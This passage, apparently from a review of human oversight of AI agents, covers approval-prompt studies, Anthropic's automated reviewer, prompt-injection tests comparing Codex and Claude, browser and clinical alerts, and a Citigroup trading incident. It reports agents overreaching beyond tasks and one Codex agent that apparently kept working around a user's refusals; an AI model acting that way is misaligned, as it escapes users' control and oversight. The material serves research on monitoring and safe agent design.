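The first term is the repeated work that the check avoids. The agent makes an average of h·(1 − p)/p errors in the first half, and without the check each of them would force it to redo the whole second half as well. The second term is the time the user saves by not searching the first half for an error in the second. With the image-editing values, the results are:

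| Steps in the task | Repeated work avoided | Diagnosis avoided | Net effect of a ten-second check halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 seconds | 1.0 seconds | 5.1 seconds lost |
| 6 | 8.9 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 0.9 seconds saved |
| 12 | 35.6 seconds | 6.2 seconds | 31.8 seconds saved |

The full model allows any number of checks and gives each step its own accuracy, so it places more checks around the steps most likely to fail. In a simulated task of 16 equally reliable steps, it scheduled a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, and only at the end when accuracy reached 99%. Zhou and colleagues based their accuracy figures on agents that newer ones have since outperformed, so a schedule designed purely to save time would probably contain fewer checks now.

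But saving time is a poor reason to drop a check before an irreversible action. An agent that emails the wrong customer once in 1,000 attempts rarely wastes anyone's time, but nobody can unsend the email. Unlike the general cost rule, this model leaves out such losses because it measures only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest making some checks mandatory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

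The model also assumes that the user notices every error when she checks. Once she confirms a step, the model treats all earlier steps as correct. If she overlooks an error at a halfway check, she will later start her search after the step that caused it, so a careless early check can make diagnosis harder than no check would.

### A test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people from a university community supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played *Overcooked*. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with each schedule, and the agent made its error at the same point both times. Each person also did one task in which the agent made no error.

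Intermediate checks reduced the average task time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds with a check only at the end to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was about 48 seconds for shopping, 49 for the game and 17 for image editing. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

The benefit depended heavily on where the agent went wrong. Intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The average reduction of 13.54% therefore depends on the researchers' mix of early, middle and late errors. An agent that usually fails at the final payment page would gain little from earlier checks.

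Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the total time, while confirming and diagnosing took 54 seconds per task. People who do other work while the agent runs may not mind if it takes half a minute longer, but each extra check interrupts them. Most participants said the checks did not disrupt them, but they had nothing else to do. Some of the agent's working time was also probably simulated, so participants may not have experienced all of the waiting. Seven tasks at the average length would take almost 29 minutes, but sessions lasted about 15.

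The experiment gives good evidence that checks during a long task can help. It gives less support for the exact points where the model places them, because no participant tried evenly spaced checks or checks at points chosen by an experienced user.

### Approving a plan first

Since early errors waste the most work, an agent could show its plan before it starts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four strategies, including plan-based supervision. Forty-eight participants supervised computer-use agents, which operate a screen much as a person would, on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person stayed involved.

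Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening to the same degree once such an action became visible.

The payment to Harlow Print shows how that could happen. If an agent plans to pay the wrong supplier, the user can correct the plan before any money moves. But if the plan is "Pay the invoice from Harlow Print", the plan is right and the agent may still misplace the decimal point when paying. Approving the plan doesn't help the user notice the wrong amount, and may make her less inclined to look for it.

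Chen and colleagues also found that to intervene, people needed both a stop button or similar control and the recognition that a particular moment called for their judgement. If an agent pauses the same way before a payment as before opening a page, the pause does little to mark the payment as riskier. Participants rated no strategy best in every respect, and their trust in particular varied with the context. A company therefore can't assume that the strategy its users like best will also help them intervene.

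### Rules that users write themselves

An agent can follow standing rules that the user sets before work begins, instead of asking at certain steps. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Everyone supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant dealt with email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

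One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight and leaving ten for the participant to decide. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

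| | Approval of every action | Automated review, then a person | The user's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |
| Overreach approved when shown to a person | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules cut the number of prompts but blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Including the time to set the rules, the group with rules took about 13 seconds less than the group that approved every action, but the interval runs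 from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more. Over weeks of use, the time saved on prompts could add up, since people would set the rules only once.

Most of the rules left the decision until an action came up. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Of the 245 overreach actions, the "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants. They approved 133 of these, so about nine out of ten overreach actions that went ahead had a person's explicit approval.

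"Ask" was often a sensible choice. A person who wants the assistant to book a ride can't forbid all spending, and if she allows all spending, the assistant can also buy the lounge pass. A narrower rule, such as "rides to the airport, up to $60", could remove the need to ask, but users could not set one with the four categories.

Broad categories are only part of the explanation, however. Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so choosing "never" would have blocked only overreach, but just ten of the 35 participants chose it. If everyone had, and their other decisions had stayed the same, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 39.6% to 54.3%. The participants didn't know in advance, though, what the assistant would try to do.

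It is less clear why people in this group approved so much of what they saw. Part of the reason may be that people who had chosen "never" for a category, and would presumably have refused its actions, saw no prompts about them. But this explains only a small part of the gap. Even if those people had refused every action their rules blocked, 60% of the overreach would still have gone ahead, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. People may also have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk, so later prompts seemed like a formality, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling didn't indicate how much overreach they blocked.

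Some approvals may not have been errors, because a user can extend a task when the agent asks. Many people may have found it helpful for the agent to call the airport to confirm the flight, and at least 84% of those asked in each group approved that call. The pattern remains when the call is excluded, with approval rates of 32% when every action required approval, 40% with automated review and 61% with rules.

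The automated review in this experiment sorted the actions very well, passing all seven overreach actions to a person along with only three required ones. Each person saw eight fewer prompts than when people approved every action, and overreach made up 70% of the prompts instead of 39%. People in this group still blocked slightly less overreach, although research on rare targets would suggest that people catch more harmful requests when such requests are more common.

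Yan worked alone, without institutional funding, and decided which actions counted as overreach. Yan registered the main analysis in advance but had no access to an ethics board. The first recruits were assigned to the three groups at random, but later recruits all joined the group with rules. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap between using rules and approving every action was 25.0 points, so the later recruits did not create the result, but only 16 of those 94 had used rules. The study also covered only one scripted day, which took about 11 minutes and had nothing real at stake. People who have to live with their rules might tighten them after an unwanted purchase.

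The experiment used categories that Yan had checked by hand, but in a real product, standing rules would also depend on software to recognise which actions they cover. A separate test used a language model to sort tools into categories from their descriptions. In that test, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and stopped 4% of those it should not have. Passing uncertain cases to the user cut the share of missed tools to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%, counting unnecessary prompts as wrong stops. When the model repeated the task on ten tools that Yan chose because they were hard to classify, it gave five of them different action labels.

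Yan suggests showing users how many prompts an "ask" rule is likely to cause before they choose it. Software could also propose narrower rules based on their answers. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same colleague, it could offer to allow messages to that colleague but keep asking about new recipients. The evidence on approvals gives some reason for caution, because if people approve most of what they see, rules based on their past answers could turn careless approvals into permanent permissions.

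### A person or an automated reviewer

In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer passed risky actions to a person. Anthropic tested its own automated reviewer, which makes the decision itself. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

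The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked it in 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

Fatigue explains less of this failure than the decline might suggest, because the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Turan's simulated reviewer caught 20% even when exhausted, more than these testers caught at their best. Fewer prompts might have brought the testers back to 17%, but in the running example, asking a person is worthwhile only if she catches at least 28%.

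The decline may also have causes other than fatigue. Anthropic does not report whether it assigned testers at random to see the dangerous command early or late, or how many saw it after 50 prompts. Testers who got through many prompts in a session may have been the ones who read them least. The dangerous command was also rare, appearing among dozens of harmless ones.

Both rates for people are far below those in the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, where harmful actions were common and participants' task was to judge them. Anthropic's testers were trying to complete a coding task and saw one dangerous prompt without warning. In that respect the test was closer to ordinary programming, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to habitual approval.

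In other respects the test was less realistic. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they knew they were being evaluated. A tester could have read the command, assumed it could do no harm in a test environment, and approved it to get on with the work. The study would have recorded that tester as having missed the danger. Anthropic's article calls the participants professional testers, while a chart caption quoted by the software developer Simon Willison calls them paid developers. The difference matters because a tester who rarely uses typed commands may not have understood the one on the screen.

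Anthropic was testing its own product, and in the same article it advertises longer uninterrupted work as a benefit of automated review. The research company recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic chose the comparison. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the test is weak evidence about subtler cases, such as a supplier's changed bank details or an attachment containing too much data. In Anthropic's earlier test on real cases of overreach, the reviewer missed 17%. Willison points out that even at 89%, 11% of dangerous commands can still run.

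The article also does not report how often the testers or the automated reviewer wrongly vetoed the harmless prompts in the same sessions, so the 89% alone does not establish good judgement. This omission matters less for deciding whether to use such a reviewer when harm is expensive. In the running example, where a wrongly blocked action costs $5, the automated reviewer would be worth having unless it blocked more than about 36% of harmless actions, leaving aside its running costs. Its false-veto rate in the earlier test was 0.4%. But if blocking an urgent action costs thousands of dollars, even a rate of a few per cent could outweigh the benefit.

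### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic also reports how the two sets of decisions overlapped. The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people refused six that the automated reviewer allowed. From these figures it is possible to work out how different combinations would have performed, provided that neither side would have changed its decisions because of the other:

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
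|---|---|
| A person decides alone | 143 |
| The automated reviewer decides alone | 937 |
| Either one can stop the command | 943 |
| A person can overrule every automated block | 137 |

Having people check every command the automated reviewer allowed would have stopped only six more commands. If people had caught its misses at the same rate as they caught dangerous commands in general, they would have stopped about 16. The commands the automated reviewer missed therefore seem to have been hard for people to catch too. A second reviewer, human or automated, adds little if both reviewers overlook the same things.

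The greater danger, shown in the last row, is that most of the protection could disappear if every automated block becomes a question that the user can dismiss with one click. People would probably be more careful with a prompt that carried a warning than with the ordinary-looking ones in this study, so the real figure should be higher than 137. But the group with automated review in Yan's experiment also received a well-chosen set of risky actions and approved 46% of the overreach, although those prompts carried no warning either.

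The product itself falls between these arrangements. After a block, the agent sometimes asks the user for permission. Anthropic designed the automated reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords outside the organisation. To take such an action, a user has to leave the automated mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own rules that apply even when a user asks for an exception.

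Unlike most of the participants' rules in Yan's experiment, these rules settle the decision before the prompt appears. They also move the decision from the user to her employer or the product's maker, who may know the risks better but knows less about the task. Such a rule would suit publishing the company's customer database, which hardly any task requires, but not deleting a remote branch, which the user sometimes asks for.

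## Observation of approval prompts in everyday use

People in experiments know they are being studied and seldom have anything of their own at stake. Records of everyday use show how people answer prompts in their own work, but rarely whether the answers were right. Most such records for AI agents date from 2026. Browser makers and hospitals have studied similar questions for much longer, and their results help interpret the newer figures.

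### Browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Each warning filled the page, and the user could leave or click through to the website. Malware and phishing warnings appeared for sites listed as spreading malicious software or stealing passwords. Certificate warnings appeared when the browser could not confirm a site's identity, which can mean an attack, but often means the site's owner has set up the server badly.

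| Share of warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, and most people heeded them. Users dismissed certificate warnings, which include many false alarms, far more often. The data come only from people who had agreed to share them, and the Firefox certificate figure comes from users of a test version.

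Part of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings may exist because Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one suspicious site but visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings, or 50%, and Chrome would record nine in ten, or 90%, for the same behavior. An agent's approval rate also depends on whether the product can save approvals. If it can't save a user's approval of a harmless command, every run of that command adds another approval to the count.

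The design of a warning also affected how often people clicked through it. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's certificate warning. These users clicked through 56.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's own warning. The researchers estimated that design, including an extra dialog in Firefox, explained between a third and a half of the gap in click-through rates between the browsers. Adding a picture of a policeman did not help. Nor did requiring a simple second click, since 98% of people who made the first click also made the second. The researchers suspect that the wording, the layout or the choice of default button made the difference.

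Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error more often and more quickly than the rarer ones. They may have stopped reading it or learned that it was usually a false alarm. More technical users were not always more cautious. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, clicked through 18.2% of Firefox's malware warnings, compared with 7.1% for Windows users, but Windows users clicked through Chrome's malware warning more often than Linux users did.

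### Clinical alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about risks such as dangerous drug combinations, and doctors can override an alert by placing the order anyway. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in England, who overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

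In many of the studies in the review, pharmacists or doctors also checked whether the overrides were appropriate by comparing the stated reasons with patients' records and clinical guidelines. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The proportion varied greatly by type of alert. In one study, doctors overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 60.2% of drug interaction alerts. The assessors considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the interaction overrides.

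*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and that only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides were appropriate. If the sample is typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 55% of all the alerts. The 40 prescribers who each received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others averaged 70%. Repeated alerts may have fatigued these prescribers, but their patients may also have been different.

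In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, many doctors accepted an alert but later ordered the same prescription again. The researchers counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override, which a log of clicks alone would have missed. An agent can similarly bypass a refusal by using a different command to reach the same result.

### What users of Claude Code approve

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August, but Anthropic does not explain the increase. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the two figures may cover different groups of users. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

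These rates cover only the prompts that people still receive. A quarter of interactive sessions start in "bypass permissions" mode, which switches prompts off. As of June 2026, 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

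Many of these rules are much broader than they look. For example, some allow every command that starts with "python", so the agent can write any Python program and run it without a prompt. Anthropic considers such permissions essentially equivalent to allowing everything. A user who writes such a rule to avoid prompts about harmless tests will also get no prompt before a Python program deletes her files.

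### Have people stopped reading?

A high approval rate can't show by itself whether people have stopped reading or nearly all the requests are harmless. With the symbols used earlier, the rate equals

p·(1 − d) + (1 − p)·(1 − f)

where p is the share of harmful requests, d is the reviewer's catch rate and f is her rate of false vetoes. If one request in 500 is harmful and she refuses 3% of harmless ones, a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests approves 96.8% of everything. If she catches only 13.6%, she approves 97.0%. Harmful requests are so rare that the approval rate mostly reflects how often she refuses harmless ones.

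The 39% rejection rate for plans fits the idea that people read plans more closely than prompts, but it doesn't prove it. A plan contains many decisions, and a user can reject it because she dislikes one of them. If she paid the same attention throughout and objected to 3% of individual decisions, she would reject a plan containing 16 decisions about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶). She may also reject a plan just to improve it, while refusing a single command halfway through a task delays the work.

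Better evidence comes from surveys and from tests with planted requests. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their care in self-reports. Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, far fewer than these answers would suggest.

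Most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic says so, and its automated reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. The two readings are therefore compatible. A programmer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has learned that reading them rarely helps, and she will probably approve the next one without reading it.

### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic responded by letting software answer most of the prompts. In auto mode, most actions never reach the reviewing model. The software always allows reading and searching files. It also always allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. The user's narrow rules still apply, but the software suspends broad ones, such as permission for all Python commands. The model reviews the remaining actions, including most typed commands, requests to websites, and changes to files outside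 the project.

In the first stage, the model gives only a quick yes or no on whether to block the action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information in a second stage and reasons step by step before deciding.

| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
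| Artificial attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful stage can correct false vetoes but can't catch anything the fast stage let through. Per 10,000 harmless actions, it releases about 810 that the fast stage would have blocked. It also wrongly releases about a tenth of the cases of overreach.

In the running example, where one action in 500 is harmful and causes a $1,000 loss, the careful stage is worthwhile only if a false veto costs more than about $2.57. A single retry by the agent may well cost less. But false vetoes add up, because the software goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session. That would happen after about 235 harmless actions with the fast stage alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

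Anthropic gives the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the results that its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the model to approve an action, and instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page don't reach the model. In Anthropic's tests, the model did worse on the cases of overreach when it also saw the explanations and results. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these cases but blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for.

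Because the results are left out, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since added a few facts from more reliable sources. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, for instance, the reviewer sees which files have changed. It also sees whether a shared project is public or private before the agent sends code there.

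The reviewer then compares the action with more than 20 rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and what the user has said. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It treats "Can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. By default it trusts only the project the agent is working in, though users can add their company's own servers. A separate check scans web pages and files for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

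After repeated blocks, the software goes back to asking for manual approval, or ends the run if the agent is working in the background with nobody at the screen. The person is therefore brought back just when the agent has repeatedly tried things that looked dangerous. She gets fewer prompts, but each is more likely to matter, and she may have followed little of the work that led to it.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) is a collection of customer stories about auto mode that Anthropic publishes as marketing. Claude Code worked nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did with manual approval. At Gusto, a business software company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. However, false vetoes alone could produce the same figure. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions,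 a session with 26 of them under review has a 10% chance of at least one block.

Some customers make exceptions to automatic approval. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own code, but approves each comment himself when the agent reviews a colleague's work. A Gusto engineer goes back to checking every call by hand when he works on live systems. A manager at Garner Health has set the reviewer not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. All three want to decide for themselves when an action affects somebody else or a mistake would be serious.

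### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

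These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag all the harmful sessions, and flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automated ones in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes are equally safe. Anthropic does not report how often its systems flagged each kind of session, so readers can't rule out that different flagging rates explain the gap.

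Users also chose their own mode. If others behave like the engineer at Gusto, manual sessions will include more work on live systems, where an agent can do damage that scores seven or higher. An ordinary practice project may contain nothing valuable enough for even a reckless agent to do that much damage. Some commands in manual sessions may also have run without a prompt because of an old standing rule, in which case no one failed to catch them.

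Agents in auto mode run for longer without stopping, so each session may give them more opportunities to do harm. That would probably raise their share, yet it was still lower. Anthropic found the same pattern at every level of severity it tested. But it was assessing its own product, and it reports neither the number of sessions nor any human check of the model's ratings. The comparison is consistent with automated review being safer, but it can't show how much of the difference the reviewer caused. Randomly assigning users to a mode would answer that question much better.

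### Approval in OpenAI's Codex

Salerno and colleagues report from OpenAI's documentation that Codex users can approve a request once or for a longer period, such as the whole session, and that companies can set limits on the sandbox centrally and keep logs of what the agent did. The logs would suit many of their survey respondents, 58% of whom wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity.

Codex also has an automated mode, Auto-review. Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare it with auto mode in 72 scenarios in which an attacker had planted instructions, each run ten times. With Auto-review, 5.83% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, while none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode.

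Results without any reviewer suggest that Anthropic's apparent advantage comes from its models rather than its reviewer. With permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. With full access, GPT-5.6 Sol was vulnerable to 19.03% of attacks, and OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, cut that by more than two-thirds. The test therefore provides very little evidence about which company's reviewer is better.

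Trajectory Labs supplied its own connection to the browser, so the test left out protections built into either company's browser tools. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. All the scenarios involved attackers, while most of the damage in the file reports came from agents that misunderstood a task or went too far.

### How developers supervise agents

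Two interview studies describe what happens around approval prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115. Participants in both studies were volunteers describing their own habits.

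Much of the supervision happens before the agent starts. Developers in the first study wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked out plans with it. They also divided large jobs into small pieces to make each result easier to check. They rarely watched the agent at work and mostly reviewed the code afterwards. Half of the people in the 2026 survey set limits in advance and half checked the result at the end, but 69% said they sometimes interrupted or redirected an agent while it worked. The two studies need not contradict each other, because someone can interrupt an agent now and then without watching it closely, and the 2025 group gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly.

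People checked more carefully when more was at stake. One developer in the first study read and approved every line of code for important systems, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. In the survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain wider system permissions more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Deadlines made people less careful. A practitioner with three hours to deliver a feature told Salerno and colleagues that he would not read anything and would ship the code if it worked.

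Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers use when they review finished work:

- They treat the agent's plan as a true account of what it did.
- They take passing tests as proof that the code is right.
- They skim the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trust the agent when they don't know the subject themselves.

Each shortcut saves a lot of reading, and the researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. But the shortcuts fail in predictable situations. An agent can depart from its plan, and participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the hidden defects in code that passed its tests. The last shortcut is the hardest to replace. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

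People also found code harder to review the less of it they had written. One developer spent a long time changing a font size because she first had to understand the code the agent had produced. Whenever an agent fixed an error, people felt they had to recheck everything in case it had changed something else. Better displays can reduce this work, but they can't give reviewers the knowledge they would have gained by writing the code.

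The scope of an approval or refusal was not always clear. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but it changed others as well. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. He believed it had found a way around his refusals and could not tell whether it was still respecting them. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user who refuses to let an agent read her password file could also forbid any other method that needs the password.

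They also warn product makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because a user who clicks "Allow" 50 times may just be tired or running late.

### Automated review or support for human judgement

Anthropic argues that automated review should replace most prompts because few people read every command carefully all day, and many have already switched the prompts off. An automated reviewer doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's test it stopped many more of the dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

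Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) start from the same fatigue but argue for a different conclusion in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more a system automates, the less practice its operators get for the rare moments when they have to take over. A programmer who only approves code gradually loses the skill to judge it, and a beginner may never develop that skill.

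Mitchell and colleagues add that poor approvals could make agents worse. Developers often train models on what people accept. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next review even less careful. They predict this effect but present no measurements from a deployed agent that show it.

They want companies to design the work around the reviewer. She would record her own view before seeing the agent's, and software would group related actions so that she can judge them together. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. Planted errors would show when her attention had dropped, and missing one could lead to a rest or more training. The authors accept automated checks as a supplement for properties that need no judgement. They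 also admit that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to rate staff.

The best answer to Anthropic is that its test measured people using a poor interface. The testers saw isolated commands in the middle of other work, with nothing to help them judge the consequences. Their 13.6% shows how badly that arrangement works, but not how well people could do with better support. Anthropic's results also suggest that human judgement is still needed to establish what the user authorised. When its automated reviewer misses overreach, it has usually identified the danger but misinterpreted the user's authorisation. The user knows what she meant by "clean up", and making the software more consistent doesn't supply that knowledge.

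Anthropic could point out that people avoid safeguards that slow them down, as the poor ratings for Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs suggest. A quarter of Claude Code sessions already begin without approval prompts, and a more demanding interface could raise that share. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike such designs, but many of their remedies depend on employers who can enforce breaks and rotation, and a programmer working alone has nobody to enforce them.

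The two positions also rest on different kinds of evidence. Anthropic has a large amount of data, but it comes from its own product and covers short periods. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of automation research, much of it about other tasks, and have not tested their proposals in combination on people who supervise agents. The interviews give them some support, since developers described feeling distant from code they had not written. That support is not fully independent, because Passi is an author of both papers. Neither interview study measured anyone's skills over time.

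The case for automated review is stronger for single commands with recognisable dangers, because software stays consistent where people get tired and inattentive. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove many of these prompts, by setting limits in advance and checking routine properties automatically. But Anthropic's approach assumes that a person will judge well when a prompt appears after hours without one, and Mitchell and colleagues doubt this unless she practises regularly. To test it, a company could assign some programmers to auto mode and others to auto mode with regular unaided work and planted test requests. After six months, it could give both groups the same rare, difficult decisions and count how many each got right.

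## Incident reports: wrong approvals and late vetoes

Incident reports describe a single event in detail, often including what was on the screen, how long the person had to respond and what happened afterwards. Logs of everyday use cover many decisions but rarely record what a wrong one led to. Of the four cases below, one involves an agent built on a language model, and the others involve a bank, a fleet of driverless taxis and an air defence system. In all four, software carried out an action that a person could, at least in principle, have refused or stopped.

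### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one box

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London set out to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the incident that followed. The two UK regulators fined the bank's London trading company a total of £61.6 million for weak controls.

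One of the tools for building such a basket of shares was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into a program called PTE. PTE accepts a basket's size either in dollars or in units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so PTE created orders for 349 stocks worth a total of $444 billion. In Norman's terms this was a slip, because the trader put the right number in the wrong box.

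The trader checked the order's size in a field that normally shows a basket's total value. That field took the index price from an outside data feed, which was unavailable that morning. PTE used a price of −1 instead, so the field displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

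At 08:56, PTE opened a box with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard stops and the rest were soft. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing price. The box offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down. The hard stops then cancelled 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion, and PTE kept the other 291. A second box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", showed the number of remaining orders and their total value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

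The first orders reached the bank's trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader had dealt with both boxes in at most about 40 seconds. The regulators mention no time limit. Reading 711 lines at one per second would have taken nearly 12 minutes.

The algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day, which accidentally created a veto window because most of the shares were still unsold when the market began to fall. Automatic controls suspended 242 more orders. By the time the trader cancelled the rest at 09:10:30, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares. One European index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

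Two teams had a chance to veto the sale sooner. The first was a desk covering for the team that normally watched such orders, which was on leave. The desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not escalate them. Its staff were phoning other desks to find out why the market was falling, and did not at first connect the fall with their own bank. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, and got no reply.

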